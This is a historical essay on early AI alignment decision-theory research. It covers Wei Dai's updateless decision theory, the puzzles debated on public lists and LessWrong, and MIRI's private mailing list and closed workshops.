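# Private lists, closed workshops and open forums in early AI alignment theory

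## The people, the problems and the ways a venue can be closed

Agent foundations is theoretical research on how an idealised agent should reason, decide and modify itself. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and researchers hope the work will help make advanced artificial intelligence safe. The field grew up mostly outside universities. Between the late 1990s and about 2020, a few dozen people, many of them unpaid, worked on its questions through public mailing lists, a group blog, a private mailing list, invitation-only workshops, forums with many potential readers but few authors, and finally an institute that kept most of its new results private. Because one small group tried so many arrangements on closely related problems, its history bears on what researchers gain and lose by working in the open.

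The term "agent foundations" is newer than the work it describes. Early participants spoke of Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI that pursues what people value, and unfriendly AI, meaning advanced AI that does not. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation at the centre of this history, adopted "agent foundations" in July 2016 to distinguish its existing research agenda from a new one, as it explained in an update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Usage remains loose. According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, the term originally covered all of MIRI's work, but some people may use it only for the part about designing highly reliable agents.

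### What the researchers wanted to know

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explained the subject through two characters. One of them, Alexei, plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Most theories of rational choice describe someone in Alexei's position. A leading example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it considers.

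Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is too small to store an accurate model of that world, which may also contain copies of her. She is made of parts that she or someone else can alter, and her own decision is one of the facts she has to reason about. Every real AI system is in this position, and nobody had a theory of how an agent in it should think.

A small example shows how badly the ordinary tools can fail. A program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it is already certain that it will take the $5, the probability of its taking the $10 is zero, and calculating the expected value of the $10 in the usual way means dividing by zero. A program that relies on proofs can do worse. Suppose it searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". It takes the 5 if it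 finds one with x larger than y, and otherwise takes the 10. Now consider the statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". If the program found a proof of that, it would take the 5, and the statement would be true because, in logic, any "if" sentence with a false first half is true. The program can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem says that a formal system which proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. Given a long enough search, the program therefore finds its proof and takes the $5.

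Much of the early discussion started from an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick wrote about in 1969. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone.

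The argument for taking both boxes is that the player's choice can't change what is in the opaque box, so taking both always adds $1,000. The argument for taking one is that players who do so nearly always get $1,000,000. If the predictor is right with probability p, players who take one box average p × $1,000,000, while players who take both average $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. At p = 0.99 that is $990,000 against $11,000, and taking one box has the higher average whenever p exceeds 0.5005. Under causal decision theory, an action's value depends on what it causes, so the player should take both boxes. Defenders of the theory reply that the averages reflect what a choice reveals about the player, not what it causes.

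The predictor is unrealistic for a human being but not for software, since anyone with a copy of a program's code can run it and see what it does. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When a deterministic program plays against an exact copy of itself, the two must make the same move, but causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and so recommends defection. A better theory would take that logical link into account, but it would have to define what counts as a copy, such as whether to include the same algorithm in another programming language or a program that makes the same move 98% of the time. Updateless decision theory, the proposal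 that an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before seeing any evidence, was an early and influential attempt at such a theory.

### Why they thought it bore on safety

Soares and Fallenstein argued by analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution as a search through a tree of possible moves. Nobody could build the full tree, but engineers could use the description to understand what their practical shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for general intelligence. A system smarter than its designers would meet situations that no test had covered, so designers would need to understand why the system should work, beyond seeing good test results. They were most concerned about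 systems that rewrite themselves or build successors, since everything afterwards would depend on the original system's reasoning about an agent smarter than itself.

They also said they had chosen problems that could be worked on immediately, that few others were working on, whose solutions would help with safety more than with AI in general, and that people could not safely hand over to an AI.

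Not everyone who took the risks seriously accepted this. In October 2013, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and two young Stanford scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, questioned MIRI about its strategy. MIRI (2014) published the transcript. Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be built in from the ground up and that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Amodei asked why an AI would have to be dangerous just because its perception module was made of opaque, statistically learned parts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, answered that he would happily put most such modules into a safe system. He worried about the parts that control self-modification, where one error could permanently change the system's purpose. The exchange left open whether the theory was the right thing to work on at all. If it was not, working faster or more openly could not make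 up for that.

### Who they were

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Older sources shorten that name to SIAI or SingInst. The institute became MIRI in January 2013, after Singularity University, a separate organisation, had bought its annual conference; MIRI (2013) explained that people could easily confuse the two names. For most of its first decade the institute did more outreach than research. MIRI's *2013 in Review* described that year's task as turning what had been primarily an outreach organisation into a new research institute. Yudkowsky started LessWrong, the public group blog where much of the early decision theory appeared, in February 2009 with his own earlier posts on human reasoning.

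Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of the computation it runs. Wei Dai devised updateless decision theory. He was a cryptographer who had written the Crypto++ library and proposed b-money, an early digital currency. Vladimir Nesov posed the counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that became a standard test for such theories. Gary Drescher had published *Good and Real*, a book on related paradoxes, in 2006. Vladimir Slepnev wrote up decision problems on LessWrong, including some that had first come up in less public places.

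Others came to prominence through MIRI's workshops and forums. Paul Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley, when he attended the first workshop in 2012. Benja Fallenstein worked on how a system can trust its successors. Nate Soares left Google for MIRI and became its executive director in 2015. Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician, joined the staff in March 2015. Vanessa Kosoy used the mathematics of learning to develop an approach to the same questions.

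Very few people worked on early alignment theory. MIRI (2013) reported that the first workshop, in November 2012, had four participants: Yudkowsky, Christiano, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. In July 2015, MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) still described a research team of three. At the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows, which made it the largest technical group in AI safety by the count in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, ahead of Google DeepMind's three or four full-time equivalents. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety employed about 600 people by 2025, most of them doing quite different work. MIRI's group was so small that one arrival or departure could change what the field worked on.

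### Three ways to close a venue

In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, a video from the end of 2011, Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's new executive director, explained why it put little effort into academic journals. He said that publication took between four months and two years, and that most of an author's work came after acceptance. He thought the Polymath Project, in which mathematicians had solved a hard problem in public blog comments, was a better model. He said the institute had already done something similar: Yudkowsky had posted open problems in decision theory, LessWrong's readers had proposed and improved solutions, and the work had continued at a workshop and on a mailing list.

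But the mailing list was private, so it was faster than a journal only for the people on it. Everyone else might wait longer than they would have for a journal. Muehlhauser's comparison conflates read access (who may see the discussion), write access (who may contribute to it) and publication delay (how long results wait before outsiders see them). A journal restricts writing and imposes a delay, but any library can subscribe. The private list restricted both reading and writing, and set no date for release.

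| Venue | Dates | Who could read | Who could write | Delay for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public mailing lists such as everything-list and SL4 | from 1998 | anyone | any subscriber | none |
| LessWrong | from February 2009 | anyone | anyone with an account | none |
| Polymath projects (for comparison) | from 2009 | anyone | anyone | none |
| Decision theory list | about 2010 to May 2014 | members | members | no fixed limit |
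| MIRI workshops | from November 2012 | participants | participants | until someone wrote up the work |
| Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum | from November 2014 | anyone | a small membership | none once posted |
| Alignment Forum | from July 2018 | anyone | approved members | none once posted |
| MIRI's internal research | from November 2018 | staff | staff | indefinite, unless someone chose to release |

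People could get round the rules in the table. Drescher posed a problem called "agent simulates predictor" to the private list in April 2010. Slepnev published it on LessWrong in May 2011, so outsiders waited thirteen months even to see the question. Both dates come from Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory*. When a forum restricted who could write, readers who could not reply there could still reply on LessWrong.

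### Four outcomes and how to observe them

Problem selection means which questions people worked on. The evidence for it is the topics covered in posts, papers and workshop reports, and who first raised each one. The reasons behind a choice are harder to see and were not always intellectual. In the 2013 conversation, Muehlhauser gave several reasons for moving from strategy to technical research, including that technical problems attracted more capable people and more attention from academics. A venue's topics may therefore reflect whom its organisers hoped to attract as well as what they thought important.

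The evidence for a venue's speed is the time between someone posing a question and someone answering it. This measure is crude, because an easy problem gets a quick answer anywhere. An answer given in a private venue can also become public years later, so both dates need recording.

A venue that corrects errors well leaves a record of who found each mistake, where, and how soon. Dai described the first version of updateless decision theory on LessWrong, a public forum, in August 2009. Six months later, in February 2010, he posted a revision there and said in the title that it fixed a bug. Counting such cases is risky, though, because mistakes that people catch in private seldom leave a public trace. An open venue can look more error-prone than a closed one simply because outsiders can see its errors.

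The institute kept some record of how contributors first arrived. In 2009 it called LessWrong a key venue for recruitment and said that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. The stated aims of the 2013 workshops were to find people to hire, expose more researchers to the agenda and make progress on open problems. When MIRI (2014) announced that it had hired Fallenstein and Soares, it noted that Fallenstein had attended four workshops and that Soares had shown his ability at the one in December 2013. But Soares had prepared for that workshop by working through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses, so his recruitment should not be credited to the workshop alone.

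### The limits of the evidence

The archives of the private list, the workshops' working discussions and MIRI's undisclosed research are not public. Outsiders know of them only through later posts, papers and recollections, which mostly preserve ideas that somebody thought worth repeating. This can mislead, as the *Timeline of decision theory* shows. Its summary labels 2010 to 2012 "more progress" and 2012 "stagnation?". The question mark is justified, because work may have slowed or may have continued where the compilers of a public chronology could not see it.

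The same people also used several venues, often at the same time. Timelines' *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows Dai posting to the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, to everything-list from 1998 to 2010, to SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and to LessWrong from 2009. He sent an early form of updateless decision theory to everything-list in March 2006, more than three years before the LessWrong post that made it known.

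Nobody assigned problems to venues at random. Participants may have used the private list for their hardest questions, for those they thought dangerous, or for those only a few friends would follow. Researchers' pay also changed over the same years. In 2011 the institute's research associates drew no salary, and when a reader asked in the LessWrong thread *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program* whether their support allowed them to work full time, the answer was no. By the spring of 2014 MIRI was paying Fallenstein and Soares to do research full time. If the workshops of that period produced more than the blog had, salaries are as good an explanation as the workshops being closed.

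Many of the surviving accounts also come from people with a stake in them. Muehlhauser praised the speed of the private list in a video that also appealed for researchers and explained what the institute would do with more money. His testimony is useful, but a problem with a known date is better evidence, especially one like Drescher's that appears in both a closed venue and an open one.

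## Updateless decision theory on public lists and LessWrong, 1998 to 2010

Dai worked out updateless decision theory over about eleven years in discussions that anyone could read as they happened. The surviving archives preserve the dates of the main steps and the replies to most of them. The idea began as a puzzle about consciousness, and AI came into it later.

### Copied minds and mathematical structures

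On 15 January 1998 Dai told readers of the extropians list, a forum for people who hoped technology would transform human life, that he had started a new list called everything-list. Its members discussed the hypothesis that all possible universes exist. If that is true, any person has copies in many universes, and it is hard to say what someone means by the probability that "I" will see one thing rather than another.

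Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, described the difficulty using computers. If two machines independently run the same AI program on the same inputs, they should produce twice as much of the resulting experience as one machine would. Dai asked how much the second machine adds if it only copies the first one's state after every operation. He proposed an answer a week later in the same thread, and Timelines lists that message as an apparent precursor of updateless decision theory. Hal Finney, another cryptographer on the list, restated the problem on 30 January 1999. A trivial program that only counts will eventually produce every pattern, including patterns identical to human minds, so it may seem to follow that we are probably the product of such a program, a conclusion Dai was looking for a way to avoid.

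In June 1999, members of the extropians list were arguing about whether computation alone could produce conscious experience. Dai joined in and linked to the everything-list archive. In reply, Finney (1999) called the approach "fascinating and promising" but doubted that a theory of consciousness should depend on there being many universes. Because both lists were public, Dai could bring the argument to new critics with a link.

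Over the next few years, Dai increasingly posted about decisions. In June 2002 he argued against a standard rule for reasoning about one's own place in the universe, on both lists at once. Finney contributed ideas to that discussion in July that Dai later called "pretty close" to some of those behind timeless decision theory. In August 2002 Dai started a thread on a framework for decision theory across many universes. In August 2005 he raised uncertainty in mathematics on SL4, a list about the far future of AI. All these dates are in Timelines.

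The first recognisable version of the theory was a short message of 29 March 2006. Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, asked list members to think of a decision maker as a piece of mathematics inside larger pieces of mathematics. An ideal decision would then take five steps:

1. Identify the structure that corresponds to "me" at this moment.
2. Identify the larger structures that contain it.
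3. Decide which of those to care about.
4. For each option, deduce what taking it would lead to in each of those structures.
5. Take the option whose consequences are best overall.

Dai asked whether anyone disagreed that an AI should strive for this ideal. Six people replied within two days, but hardly any of them discussed decision-making. He had presented the procedure as an argument about whether physical existence differs from mathematical existence, and most replies were about existence or the meaning of "I". One reader, Bruno Marchal, thought the first step was impossible from a person's own point of view.

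The most useful reply came from Brent Meeker, who objected that Dai seemed to be treating the decision maker both as a mathematical structure and as someone outside it making choices. If the decision maker is a mathematical object, its decision would already be a mathematical fact, seemingly leaving nothing to decide. Dai answered that an agent cannot in general deduce its own decision in advance, so it has to go through the process of deciding to find out what it will decide. If it had a method for deducing its decision, someone could build an AI that applies the method to itself and does the opposite of the prediction.

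That exchange settled a real objection within a few hours, but nobody on the list developed the procedure further. Everything-list was as open as LessWrong would be three years later, so openness alone wasn't enough to attract help with the idea.

Everything-list influenced which problems the theory addressed. Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) includes how to make decisions if every possible world exists, uncertainty about one's own location, and how an agent like AIXI could care about an external world and not just its own inputs. It also includes the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes a sleeper once or twice depending on a coin toss, erases her memory in between, and asks her how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Several of these problems were regular subjects on the list years before many people connected them with AI safety.

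### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov posted the counterfactual mugging on LessWrong on 19 March 2009, a few weeks after the site opened. In the puzzle, Omega, an imaginary being that is honest and very good at predicting people, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega appears, explains all this, and tells you that the coin landed tails, and you must decide whether to pay.

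Someone who reasons from the evidence in the usual way will refuse. The coin has landed tails, the $10,000 is out of reach, and paying simply loses $100. But compare the two policies before the toss, with a perfect predictor:

- Paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.
- Refusing is worth $0.

Anyone who could bind themselves in advance would choose to be a person who pays. The predictor doesn't need to be perfect. Being a person who pays costs $50 on average, half of $100. If it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by d, the average gain is ½ × d × $10,000, which exceeds $50 whenever d is more than one percentage point.

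Nesov's puzzle separates the theories more sharply than Newcomb's problem, where the player who takes one box can still expect to find a million dollars in it. In Nesov's puzzle, the person who pays knows that nothing will come back. The argument for refusing is that the bet is already lost, and that nobody should pay for a benefit that exists only in a world that didn't happen. The argument for paying is that refusing is inconsistent, because an agent that refuses would, if it could, have rewritten itself beforehand into one that pays. Designers of self-modifying AI have reason to care about this, because a decision theory that its own users would want to replace is a poor foundation for a system that can replace it.

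### Dai's theory of August 2009

On 13 August, less than five months after Nesov's post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) offered a general method that pays. Dai presented it as a synthesis of ideas from the forum with a few of his own. Participants later named it updateless decision theory, and this first version became known as UDT1.

The agent is a program, S, that takes an input X, containing everything it remembers and perceives, and returns an output Y. The world is also a program, and it calls S at some point in its run. By returning Y, the agent determines the output of every call to S with input X, and of any logically equivalent program given that input, even one with completely different code. Since the agent can't be sure which world it lives in, it has a list of world-programs and preferences over how they all run.

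For each possible output, a component that Dai called "mathematical intuition" estimates how the world-programs would run. Write E for one way in which all of them might run, P<sub>Y</sub>(E) for the probability of E if S returns Y, and U(E) for how much the agent values E. The agent returns the Y with the highest value of

Σ P<sub>Y</sub>(E) × U(E), summed over every E.

The theory is called updateless because the agent doesn't update its probabilities on what it sees. An ordinary agent that sees tails sets the probability of heads to zero before deciding. Dai's agent uses what it sees only to identify which call it is answering, and keeps both outcomes of the coin toss in its expected-value calculation. Omega asks S for the money in one outcome and predicts what S would have said in the other. Both depend on the same output, so the agent pays. Dai wrote this as a short program, swapping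 heads and tails and giving the agent $100 to start. An agent that pays then ends with $5,050 on average and one that refuses ends with $100, so the difference is still $4,950.

Dai's second example showed how a theory that never updates can still handle ordinary learning. An urn holds five red and five white balls. The agent watches someone draw them one at a time, and before each draw it states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The best policy over all possible orders is to state the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. Updating would give the same probabilities, one half at first and then four ninths if the first ball is red. Updating is good policy in cases like this, where the agent's present actions affect nothing in the worlds it has ruled out.

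*Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post from November 2010, put the idea more simply by saying that you should act as all of your copies at once until you learn which one you are.

Dai said in the original post that the theory was missing two large pieces. Nobody knew how to build the mathematical intuition, which has to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts the agent hasn't proved, or how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Other participants raised the same problems. One argued that anyone who writes the puzzle as a program has already decided which parts of the world depend on the agent's choice, which the theory was supposed to determine. A defender replied that the world-program is part of the problem description, and that describing the problem is just as hard in English.

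### Timeless decision theory before its publication

Dai began his post by saying that there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing timeless decision theory any time soon. Yudkowsky had held the theory for years, and people on LessWrong referred to it constantly. One reader of Dai's post complained that people wrote about the unpublished theory "as though it refers to something real", and asked those who used the name what they thought they were talking about.

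Because Yudkowsky had not published his theory, other people had to guess at it from his comments. Dai said he wrote when he did because he had stopped expecting Yudkowsky's paper, so the delay may have brought updateless decision theory into the open sooner. That effect was accidental, and it depended on Dai having worked on similar questions for a decade.

Discussion moved quickly after Dai posted his version, and Timelines counts 142 comments on it. In the comments, Yudkowsky explained more of his theory than readers had seen before, largely because Dai disagreed with him about a hard case. In this case, Omega asks two people to each design an AI. The AIs will face puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, then play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against each other without seeing each other's code. Dai thought that the human designers would defect if they played, and would therefore want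 their AIs to defect, even if that meant adding an exception to an otherwise sound theory.

Yudkowsky replied that the decisions were less independent than Dai supposed. Dai was reasoning about what any competent designer would do, and if that reasoning holds for every designer, their choices are linked. An agent using timeless decision theory would cooperate only if its cooperation made the other's cooperation sufficiently more likely. Dai then asked what would happen if one designer had a brain injury that made him defect without affecting his skill, since he would take everyone else's money. Another participant answered that such a man would merely have been lucky, since nobody can choose to have the injury without already being someone who chooses to defect.

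They did not settle the disagreement, which depended on how strongly two separate minds reasoning about the same problem are correlated. Neither theory gave a way to calculate that correlation. But the argument did at least lead Yudkowsky to state his rule in a form that other people could criticize.

On 19 August, six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky published an outline of the theory's ingredients on LessWrong. Drescher responded the next day with his own proposal, metacircular decision theory. The discussion also took up a trap that Drescher had described. Suppose an agent knows that it always picks the best option and that one of its options is worth 7. When it considers a different option, A6, it may reason that choosing A6 would show that A6 is worth at least 7, since it always picks the best. This is close to the mistake that leads a program to take the $5 bill over the $10. Dai answered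 that his agent was not programmed to think that way. To evaluate A6, it replaces itself in the world-program with an instruction to return A6 and works out the result. The reply was that the agent would still need to know how its output is connected to things like the money in a predictor's box.

Both theories recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but they differ on counterfactual mugging. An agent following the basic form of timeless decision theory updates on the result of the coin flip before it chooses, so it keeps its $100. Yudkowsky had not published an outline of the theory despite years of interest, but six days of public argument led him to write one. He issued a paper on the theory in 2010, after readers had been comparing it with Dai's for months.

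### The fault in UDT1

In February 2010, Dai found a serious mistake in his own theory. It shows up in a game much simpler than the mugging. Omega copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

UDT1 takes its input as given and looks for the best output. An agent that sees "1" has to work out what its choosing A would imply about the copy that sees "2". If choosing A implies that the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If choosing A implies that the other copy chooses B, then by the same symmetry choosing B implies that the other chooses A. Both options now seem to be worth $10, so the agent has no reason to prefer either and might as well take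 A. The other copy runs the same code, reasons the same way and also takes A, so they get nothing.

The revised theory, UDT1.1, fixes this by having the agent choose a complete policy instead of choosing each output separately. The agent ignores its input while comparing policies, each of which specifies an output for every possible input. In this problem there are only four policies.

| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy receives |
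|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | $0 |
| Second | B | B | $0 |
| Third | A | B | $10 |
| Fourth | B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way without communicating. If they settle on the third policy, copy 1 looks up its number and chooses A, while copy 2 looks up its own and chooses B.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gave the rule in mathematical form. Let f be a policy, and let M(f, E) be the probability that the world-programs run in the way E if the agent follows f. The agent calculates

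EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over every E,

and finds the policy f\* for which this is highest. Only then does it look at its input X, and it returns f\*(X). The expensive part of the calculation doesn't depend on the input at all, so an agent that remembers f\* need never repeat it.

One participant disputed that UDT1 had failed, pointing out that Dai had never specified how the mathematical intuition worked. If the agent had an intuition that connected 1 with A and 2 with B, the original theory would win the game, with $20 between the two copies. Another participant called this cheating, because the designer had put the winning strategy in by hand. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since a decision theory that works only when somebody has already solved the problem is of little use. But it also shows how much UDT1 depended on the mathematical intuition, which nobody had built.

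Dai admitted that his repair covered only agents with the same code and preferences. McAllister thought that different code would make the problem very difficult even if the agents had the same preferences. If Omega labeled the agents with a spade and a club instead of numbers, two different programs might store and order the symbols differently, and the agents would then have no shared way to break the tie. Someone suggested that the agents could coordinate by predicting each other, and Dai asked to see how that would solve even his simple example.

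The thread also shows a drawback of open forums, since some replies missed Dai's point or strayed from it. Several readers solved the puzzle themselves, by matching 1 with A and 2 with B, and thought they had answered him. He had to explain that he wanted an algorithm that would handle this problem and every other one it might face. Others debated whether spades normally come before clubs, and compared the number of search results for each order.

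Public review had not caught the mistake, although the 2009 post had been up for six months and had drawn most of its comments. Dai, the theory's author, found the counterexample himself. He could announce it on the forum, where readers could test the repair at once. He also suspected that timeless decision theory had the same fault, but said that he didn't understand that theory well enough to be sure. Yudkowsky's outline of it had appeared six months earlier, and an expert still could not check the theory for a specific error.

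### Dai's case for working in forums

In a 2017 LessWrong discussion of what motivates people to do research, another participant mentioned that Dai had come up with updateless decision theory on his own. Dai replied that the theory would probably not exist without forums like the extropians list, everything-list and LessWrong, which had given him feedback and a reason to work. He said that status was part of that reason, even for him.

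Two years later, Dai turned this into advice in *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019). It begins with his embarrassment at having to tell people that, as an independent researcher, he mostly comments on other people's posts. He had noticed that his best ideas came from doing so. Reading a post with the intention of replying showed him what he didn't know, and the fear of asking a stupid question made him learn it. Commenting also kept him up to date with other people's work, and arguments he had written for one thread often turned out to apply more widely. Following many discussions at once sometimes led him to combine partial ideas already in circulation, and he gave updateless decision theory as an example. He suggested that organisations might pay people to do research this way.

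Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, broadly agreed, but replied that many fields have plenty of ideas and lack people to show which ones matter. That usually takes long solitary work, more than anyone puts into a comment. Forum discussions also tend to wander. Two researchers may agree and leave behind a transcript of little use to anyone else, whereas a paper gives later readers the result. Dai said that nothing stops people from writing up a good discussion afterwards. Shah answered that they mostly don't. One of the people running LessWrong added that he had tried turning comment threads directly into posts, but it hadn't worked very well.

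The history of Dai's theory gives Shah some support. Readers found the 2009 post hard to follow, and at least two other people on LessWrong tried to explain the theory in 2010, before McAllister wrote out the mathematics. One participant in a later discussion had hoped to understand a post about the theory without studying Dai's originals. Dai later called his first post very informal and said he had failed to anticipate many of the problems people found afterwards.

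Shah also said that forums should work best where people can make progress by thinking harder about what they already know. Argument is less useful for a question like the population of a city, where a census will tell people more. Decision theory in 2009 suited discussion because it required no laboratory or data, and a good counterexample fitted into a paragraph. Even on Shah's view it was an easy case for Dai's method, and in 2019 he still thought forums were the better strategy for AI alignment, which he believed lacked ideas more than papers.

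It is harder to say how far to trust Dai's account. He is describing his own mind eight to ten years later, and he is one of the most productive people ever to use these forums, though thousands of others could read the same threads. He conceded that he might be an extreme outlier in finding comments so easy to write. Another LessWrong author later told him that his successes probably came from a mixture of intelligence, temperament and background knowledge, with the community as only one factor.

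The dated record supports part of what Dai said. His 2009 post, written long before he had a research method to defend, already credited ideas from the forum, and its first worked example was a puzzle Nesov had posted there in March. But Dai had set out the core of the procedure in 2006 with almost no help from the people who replied, and he found the 2010 fault himself. LessWrong's clearest contributions were hard test cases and a few readers who already cared about the same question. Dai seems to have noticed how much the choice of audience mattered. In March 2010 he went back to everything-list, where his five steps had led to no further progress, and told its members about LessWrong.

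## The private decision theory list, 2010 to 2014

By April 2010, Dai and several people who had argued about updateless decision theory in public were also writing to "decision-theory-workshop", a Google group that only its members could read. Outsiders know the list from a few messages Dai reposted years later, a problem Slepnev copied to LessWrong, and members' remarks in other threads.

### Members, invitations and topics

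The earliest message with a known date is Nesov's, from 11 April 2010. Dai answered it the next day. His answer, which he later included in the LessWrong post *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, refers to a problem that Drescher had already posed. None of this evidence shows who founded the list or when it opened. The list's name suggests that it grew out of a meeting, and so does Muehlhauser's remark that LessWrong's work on decision theory had continued at a workshop and on a mailing list. Nesov once called it the "SIAI DT list", which suggests a connection with the institute but doesn't establish that the institute ran it.

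Dai, Drescher, Nesov and Slepnev were all members of the list. The number of other members is unknown. People joined by invitation. In the comments under *Cryonics Wants To Be Big*, a LessWrong post from July 2010, Nesov referred someone he was arguing with to an explanation on the list. That person replied that they weren't on it and asked who owned it, having forgotten that they had accepted an invitation.

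The explanation concerned "ambient" decision theory, Nesov's attempt to extend Dai's theory. Nesov thought an agent might care about mathematical structures that no program captures, and that these preferences might not translate into preferences about programs. He proposed to treat the consequences of a decision as a logical theory, and the possible worlds as the structures that satisfy it. He admitted that the current version had known bugs and probably wasn't worth a newcomer's trouble. Still, a public argument had included a reference that most of its readers could not follow up.

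The list was never busy for long. In May 2011 a LessWrong commenter who apparently followed it wrote that weeks or a month could pass between emails. Three years later Nesov described it as dormant. Nobody outside the list knows when the last message was sent, or whether members lost interest, ran out of ideas or moved elsewhere.

No one publicly recorded why the list was private. Fear of helping to build dangerous AI seems unlikely to have been the original reason, because in late 2009 the institute's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* listed decision theory among the "non-dangerous" aspects of the foundations of AI.

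### Agent simulates predictor

Drescher's problem is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent but can reason about its code. The agent can run the predictor from start to finish. The boxes and sums are the usual ones. An agent using updateless decision theory as it stood in 2010 seems to go wrong as follows:

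1. It simulates the predictor and learns the forecast.
2. Having calculated the forecast, it treats it as a fixed fact, like the sum of two numbers. It no longer regards the contents of the opaque box as depending on its choice.
3. With the contents fixed, taking both boxes adds $1,000, so it takes both.
4. The predictor can't reproduce the agent's whole calculation, but it doesn't need to. It can tell from the agent's design that the agent will take both boxes whatever the forecast turns out to be.
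5. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

An agent too weak to simulate the predictor could still treat its choice and the forecast as linked, take one box and get $1,000,000. The stronger agent's extra computing power cost it $999,000. People who wanted a theory for machines much more capable than themselves had reason to worry about this.

The problem originated outside the private list. Drescher later said he had distilled it from versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Dai and others had already discussed. Dai had described one of these on LessWrong, in a comment on Yudkowsky's outline of timeless decision theory. In Dai's version, agent A must choose within 10<sup>100</sup> steps of computation, while agent B has vastly more time. As B works out what would follow from cooperating or defecting, it is likely to simulate A and learn A's move. It then defects,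 because A's move now looks fixed. Drescher replaced one player with a predictor, so only one agent had to decide.

This change quickly led to new work on the list. Nesov wanted to describe the agent's surroundings, including the predictor, as responding only to the agent's strategy (what it would do in each situation) and not to the rest of its source code. Dai replied within about a day that this wasn't possible in general, and used Drescher's trick to construct two more puzzles in which the outcome depends on how the agent reaches its decision as well as on the decision itself. In one, Omega simulates the agent for exactly 10<sup>100</sup> steps and fills the opaque box only if the simulation chooses one box in that time. The real agent has 10<sup>200</sup> steps, so it loses if it takes more than 10<sup>100</sup> to decide, even if it eventually gives the right answer. In the other, Omega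 puts $1,000,000 in each of a million boxes except the one it predicts the agent will choose, so the agent gains by being hard to predict.

### What public readers added in 2011

With Drescher's permission, Slepnev published the problem on LessWrong on 19 May 2011. He added a formal version he had worked out about a month earlier, and asked whether LessWrong's readers could produce the insights such problems needed or whether the list's members should keep working "as a small clique". The post received 76 comments, according to *Agent Simulates Predictor*, LessWrong's index page for the topic.

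Many commenters disputed the set-up. One reader thought the problem contradicted itself by assuming that the predictor both did and didn't predict correctly. Another participant replied that it does predict correctly and asked what the reader meant. Someone else began to explain why the simulation ought to leave the choice open, realised they were confused, started again and posted the result with a warning that it was full of wrong ideas. They concluded that the problem contained nothing new. Someone also suggested taking one box while fully expecting it to be empty. Answering such comments took time, and members of a small list who already shared the definitions would have had fewer of them to answer.

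One participant grew impatient and drafted a short essay in the thread against arguing about assumptions. The writer had been slow to understand Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging after refusing to accept their premises, and now thought people should explore where premises lead before judging them. This is sensible advice for a puzzle, but some of the complaints about this puzzle's assumptions were good.

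A reader pointed out that Slepnev had not said what the predictor does if it fails to find a proof either way. Slepnev later conceded that this part was underspecified, and guessed that the predictor should then leave the opaque box empty. Another reader objected that the predictor had an unfair advantage, because it could assume that the agent's system of logic was consistent but the agent could not assume the same about the predictor's. If each assumed that the other's system was consistent, both systems would be inconsistent.

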